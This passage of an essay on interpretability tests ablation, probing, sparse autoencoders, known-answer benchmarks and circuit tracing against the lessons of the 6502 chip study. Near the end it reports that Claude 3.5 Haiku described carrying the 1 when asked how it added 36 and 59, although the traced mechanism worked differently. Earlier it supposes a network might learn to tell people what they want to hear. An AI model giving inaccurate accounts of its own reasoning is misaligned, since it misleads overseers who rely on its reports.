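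A part that does this copying isn't tied to any particular subject. Suppose a researcher disables it and tests the network on three tasks, only one of which involves repeated names. The network fails only that task, so the researcher concludes that the part stores names. This is the same mistake as concluding that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong because disabling it stops only that game. The objection from designed layers therefore works well for parts that represent content but poorly for parts that perform general operations.

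The separation between layers also makes a complete explanation of the chip possible. You can explain an adder by itself because the designers connected it to the rest of the chip in a few known places. Nothing in particular about training keeps a network's parts separate like this. So although training makes it easier to find a unit that tracks something recognisable, it may make the full explanation harder to finish. The essay's conclusion is consistent with this. Its author, who presents the whole account as a guess, thinks a neuroscientist can find variables inside a language model that track the outside world, and can change the model's behaviour by changing them, but "surely not" explain the model as crisply as people can explain a processor.

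### Whether a network has a short explanation

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares language models to tomato plants, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how they work. The designers of the 6502 had to know how the chip worked to draw it, so an explanation that a small team could understand existed before anyone analyzed the chip. Nobody can be sure that such an explanation exists for a trained network, and in this respect a network may be much harder to understand than the chip.

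*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) argues from size instead. The language model GPT-3 has about 175 billion parameters, roughly 50 million times as many as the chip has transistors. If complete knowledge of the chip wasn't enough to interpret it, Seol argues, then adding so much complexity can't help. But size is a poor measure of difficulty, since a memory chip with a billion identical cells is easier to explain than the 6502. Seol also wrongly includes activation patching among methods that only map correlations. It is an experiment in which researchers replace some of a network's activations with those from another run and see how the output changes. Seol proposes building AI from structurally different modules with standard interfaces, which would make networks more like chips.

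Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, make a better case for pessimism. Kording also co-wrote the chip study, which the 2019 paper cites. Lillicrap and Kording think that understanding a system requires a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found rules like that for Go, where any short list leaves out many others that matter.

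Lillicrap and Kording expect the same of networks that deal with the everyday world, because it is full of facts that don't follow from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them. A network with as much knowledge as a person has to store a vast number of such facts. At the time, researchers couldn't readily shrink photo classifiers below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and Lillicrap and Kording don't consider even the shrunken networks understandable. They think a really useful description would let programmers write a strong Go player or image classifier without training one.

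Requiring an explanation of a network to include everything it has learned seems too demanding. You can't shorten an encyclopedia much without losing facts, but you can learn in a minute how to find an article in it. Likewise, an explanation of the 6502 doesn't have to include the contents of every game. The argument shows that the information in a large network won't fit on a few pages, but not that the way the network finds and combines that information is equally hard to describe. The difficulty is that a network, unlike an encyclopedia, may mix the information and the method for using it in the same weights.

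We can also expect some regularity in a trained network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that a network that does well on new examples must have picked up some structure in its training data. For instance, if a network learns from half of all the sums of two-digit numbers and then gets the other half right, it can't be relying on memorised answers. But people may not be able to understand the method it uses. The paper conjectures that they can, calls this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and holds that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if the conjecture is false. It cites the chip study only in a footnote, next to the narrower point that complete low-level knowledge of a system isn't the same as understanding it.

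Lillicrap and Kording accept that people may one day understand a trained image classifier, and they want researchers to try. In the meantime, they recommend studying the architecture, objective (the score that training tries to improve) and learning rule that produce a network. These fit into a few pages of code, and people already understand them. Their recommendation is close to Poggio's proposal to add learning to Marr's levels, and it may be good advice for neuroscience. But it can't replace looking inside a particular network. If telling the truth and telling people what they want to hear would earn the same score in training, the objective doesn't determine which of the two the network learned.

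## Whether interpretability methods fail in the same ways

Interpretability researchers use methods similar to those that failed on the chip. Ablation is a form of lesioning. A probe, like a tuning curve, relates activity to an outside quantity. A sparse autoencoder, like the factorisation that gave six components, rewrites activity as a weighted sum of parts. These methods might still work better on neural networks than their counterparts did on the chip, and there is now direct evidence on whether they do.

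### Removing parts

Many interpretability studies stop at roughly the same point as the lesion study of the chip. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that researchers often find a part that affects a behaviour and call it a mechanism without specifying what the part does. In one of their examples, researchers had traced a GPT model's recall of facts to its middle layers, but a later study found that changing those layers was often not a good way to edit the facts. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had found the right layers but misjudged what those layers do.

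When researchers ablate one of the network components that move information between words, later components can partly make up for the loss, which mostly does not happen in the chip. The amount they make up varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore depends on how the rest of the network reacts as well as on the missing component, and it can make that component look less important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe the opposite error in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops a finch's song at once, but a finch that loses the region permanently soon sings again. Sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream, which makes the region look more necessary than it is.

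*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues that interpretability needs better statistics, includes a toy network that shows how compensation can mislead. The input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. If you disable either part alone by setting it to 0, the output is still correct, because the other part still copies X. An experimenter who ablates one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, but disabling both leaves the output stuck at 0.

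Removing parts in combination solves this particular problem. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, including Kording, 2025) takes the Shapley values that Fakhar and Hilgetag used on their Space Invaders player and applies them to much larger networks. In the toy network, removing one copy changes nothing, but then removing the other ruins the output, so over many random orders A and B each get half the credit.

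The largest network they tested was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight sub-networks called experts. They used 1,000 random orders of the 256 experts and nine tasks: three kinds of arithmetic, recognising five languages, and naming capital cities. This took almost nine days on one graphics processor. One expert in an early layer mattered for all nine tasks. Removing it caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference. In the first six layers, the same experts tended to matter for every task. In later layers, the experts that mattered for arithmetic were mostly different from those that mattered for languages or capitals.

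Dixit and colleagues also found that the experts' scores on arithmetic predicted the effect of removing them on school maths problems, where the model normally got about 65% right. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. This is better evidence than the chip study had for its "Donkey Kong transistors", which nobody tested on another game.

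Still, these scores don't reveal causal roles. In a network that draws faces, Dixit and colleagues removed a group of units that contributed to teeth, and the network drew smiles with closed lips. We can reasonably call these units important for teeth, but the experiment doesn't show what they calculate. Dixit and colleagues themselves say that their method shows what each unit does but not how.

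Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state which operation they think a part performs, then work out what should and shouldn't change when they disturb that part. Someone could use this method to identify the broken carry in the adder described earlier. Ablation can support this kind of explanation, but the experimenter has to propose the operation first.

### Reading and decomposing activations

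A probe can find information that a network never uses. Hu and colleagues point to a similar result in people. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. The chip's brightness-tuned transistors were another example.

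A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately tested many spots in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so standard analyses found some that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

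To produce the same effect in a network, the paper took the language model BERT, replaced its weights with random numbers, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the activity correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. After correction for multiple tests, these correlations would probably no longer be significant. But a simple probe also predicted sentiment better than one might expect from a random network. This is probably because a random network still responds differently to different words, so the probe can learn which activations go with "dreadful" and which go with "superb", even though the network itself has learned nothing about film reviews.

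The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, just under 1%. On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. When probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, the final layers of another small language model clearly beat the randomised copies.

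Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found apparently interpretable features in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, even when the weights were random. So the fact that a person can recognise a feature isn't by itself evidence that training created it. Hu and colleagues add that separately trained sparse autoencoders can find different individual features that occupy the same broader regions of activation space. In that case, the region is a safer finding than any one feature.

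Comparing with random networks takes little effort and researchers should probably do it routinely, but it wouldn't have caught the mistake in the chip study. A randomly wired 6502 couldn't run Space Invaders at all, so the real chip's brightness-tuned transistors would easily have beaten the control. Their activity does come from the chip's real computation, but it is a mistake to think that the computation is about brightness.

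*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Suppose a researcher looks for a circuit in the toy network by disabling everything outside a candidate set of parts and checking whether the output is still right. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't settle which explanation to choose, because A and B are the same size.

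A different experiment can separate these explanations. If the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas someone who thinks the circuit is B alone would have predicted 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the explanation that includes both. These experiments were easy to find because we knew the network's design. Finding such experiments is an unsolved problem in large networks, where backup routes may operate only on some inputs.

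### Networks with known answers

Jonas and Kording wanted researchers to test their methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers have since built networks for this purpose. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose two main kinds of instruction match the two main kinds of transformer layer. One kind of instruction transforms the value at each position in a text separately, and the other gathers values from several positions and averages them.

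One program that Tracr translates into a network calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". For the text "xacx", the program marks each x with 1 and everything else with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr translates each step into a block of weights, using a library of hand-made parts, and arranges the blocks in layers. It also gives every variable its own directions in activation space, so no two variables overlap. Researchers can then run an interpretability method on the network and compare its answer with the program.

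Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, object that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and none of their features overlap. Lindner and colleagues had already tried to make them more realistic by compressing the activations into fewer dimensions. One compressed network still sorted numbers almost perfectly, but it stored each number's target position in a different way, so the original program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

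Gupta and colleagues instead trained ordinary transformers to follow a program's steps as well as give its answers. They ran the program on two inputs, copied one intermediate value from the second run into the first, and recorded the resulting output. They then made the corresponding swap inside the network and adjusted its weights if its output differed from the program's. They also swapped activations in parts of the network that had no counterpart in the program, and penalised the network if this changed its output. Without this penalty, parts outside the intended circuit helped compute the output.

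They built 86 networks this way and used 16 of them to compare automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, found the true circuits more reliably than subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). In earlier comparisons, which relied largely on circuits people had worked out by hand, the two had performed about equally well. A quicker method that estimates the effects of interventions did badly, but a refined version did about as well as ACDC.

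Known answers can reveal differences that researchers would otherwise miss, although the answers here aren't perfect. The special training left the networks with very small gradients, which may have put some methods at an unfair disadvantage. When Gupta and colleagues set parts to zero instead of swapping their activations, parts outside the official circuits sometimes affected the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean that the circuits "are not entirely true". The networks are also tiny, and each runs only one algorithm, so a method's success on them proves much less than its failure would. Gupta and colleagues argue, much as Lazebnik did about the radio, that a method that fails on these networks won't succeed on large ones.

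*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods on five models and four tasks. One part of the benchmark scores a proposed circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. The other tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, by checking whether changing the variable there changes the output as expected. The best method for finding variables was a supervised one, in which researchers specify the variable to look for. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained without this information, did no better than single neurons. This fits Jonas and Kording's view that better theory would have helped most with understanding the chip.

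Scores on the benchmark have since improved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition based on it, in which methods that look for variables with more flexible, non-linear functions brought substantial gains. It's hard to say how much of this is progress in understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that a flexible enough method can get a high score even if the network doesn't work in the proposed way. Reproducing behaviour isn't a decisive test of a circuit either, since A alone would pass that test perfectly in the toy network.

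### Checking an explanation by what it predicts

The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay has a more basic objection to testing methods on systems where the answer is known. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022), she argues that people who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when they partly relied on their own knowledge. Jonas and Kording used such knowledge to interpret the chip's six components. Lindsay also worries that researchers choose neat test cases and so end up with methods that find only the kind of neat mechanism they expected.

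Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis about how the network works, use the hypothesis to predict the result of a new experiment, and then run it. With an artificial network, they can't blame a failure on neurons they didn't record. Lindsay and the computer scientist David Bau made the case again in 2023. Northeastern University's *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* quotes them as calling this a "much-needed test" of the tools.

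The objection is fair, but it applies mostly to methods that rely heavily on human interpretation. Gupta and colleagues' comparison was largely automatic. One program lists the connections it identifies as part of the circuit, and another counts the mistakes. Testing a method against known answers can also show what it missed, which is harder to learn from a successful prediction. A successful prediction is strong evidence only if rival explanations predicted something else.

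Anthropic's work on circuit tracing is probably the best example of interpretability that meets this standard. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for some of the model's layers, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they then graphed which features influenced which others in producing the answer.

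One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't explain that result. An ablation would have shown only that the Texas features matter, whereas the swap shows that later parts of the model use them to determine which state's capital to give. The graph also included a weaker, direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used both reasoning and a shortcut, a little like the toy network with two copies.

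The researchers also found a method of addition they couldn't have taken from a textbook. To add 36 and 59, the model used one route to estimate the answer and another to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The 6502 adds with a chain of carries. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its explanation also described carrying the 1, as taught in school. A researcher who looked only for carries, or who believed that explanation, would have missed the method the model used. This is close to what Lindsay asked for, a tool that reveals a mechanism nobody had expected.

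The standard analyses of the chip produced no account like this. But the Anthropic researchers said that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are mostly successes. The stand-in reproduces the model imperfectly, so some of each graph consists of errors that nobody can interpret. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and people have to group and label the features by hand. The original method treated the model's attention to earlier words as given, so it couldn't explain cases where the important step was choosing which word to attend to. Later in 2025, Anthropic researchers extended the graphs to show which pairs of features make the model attend to one word rather than another.
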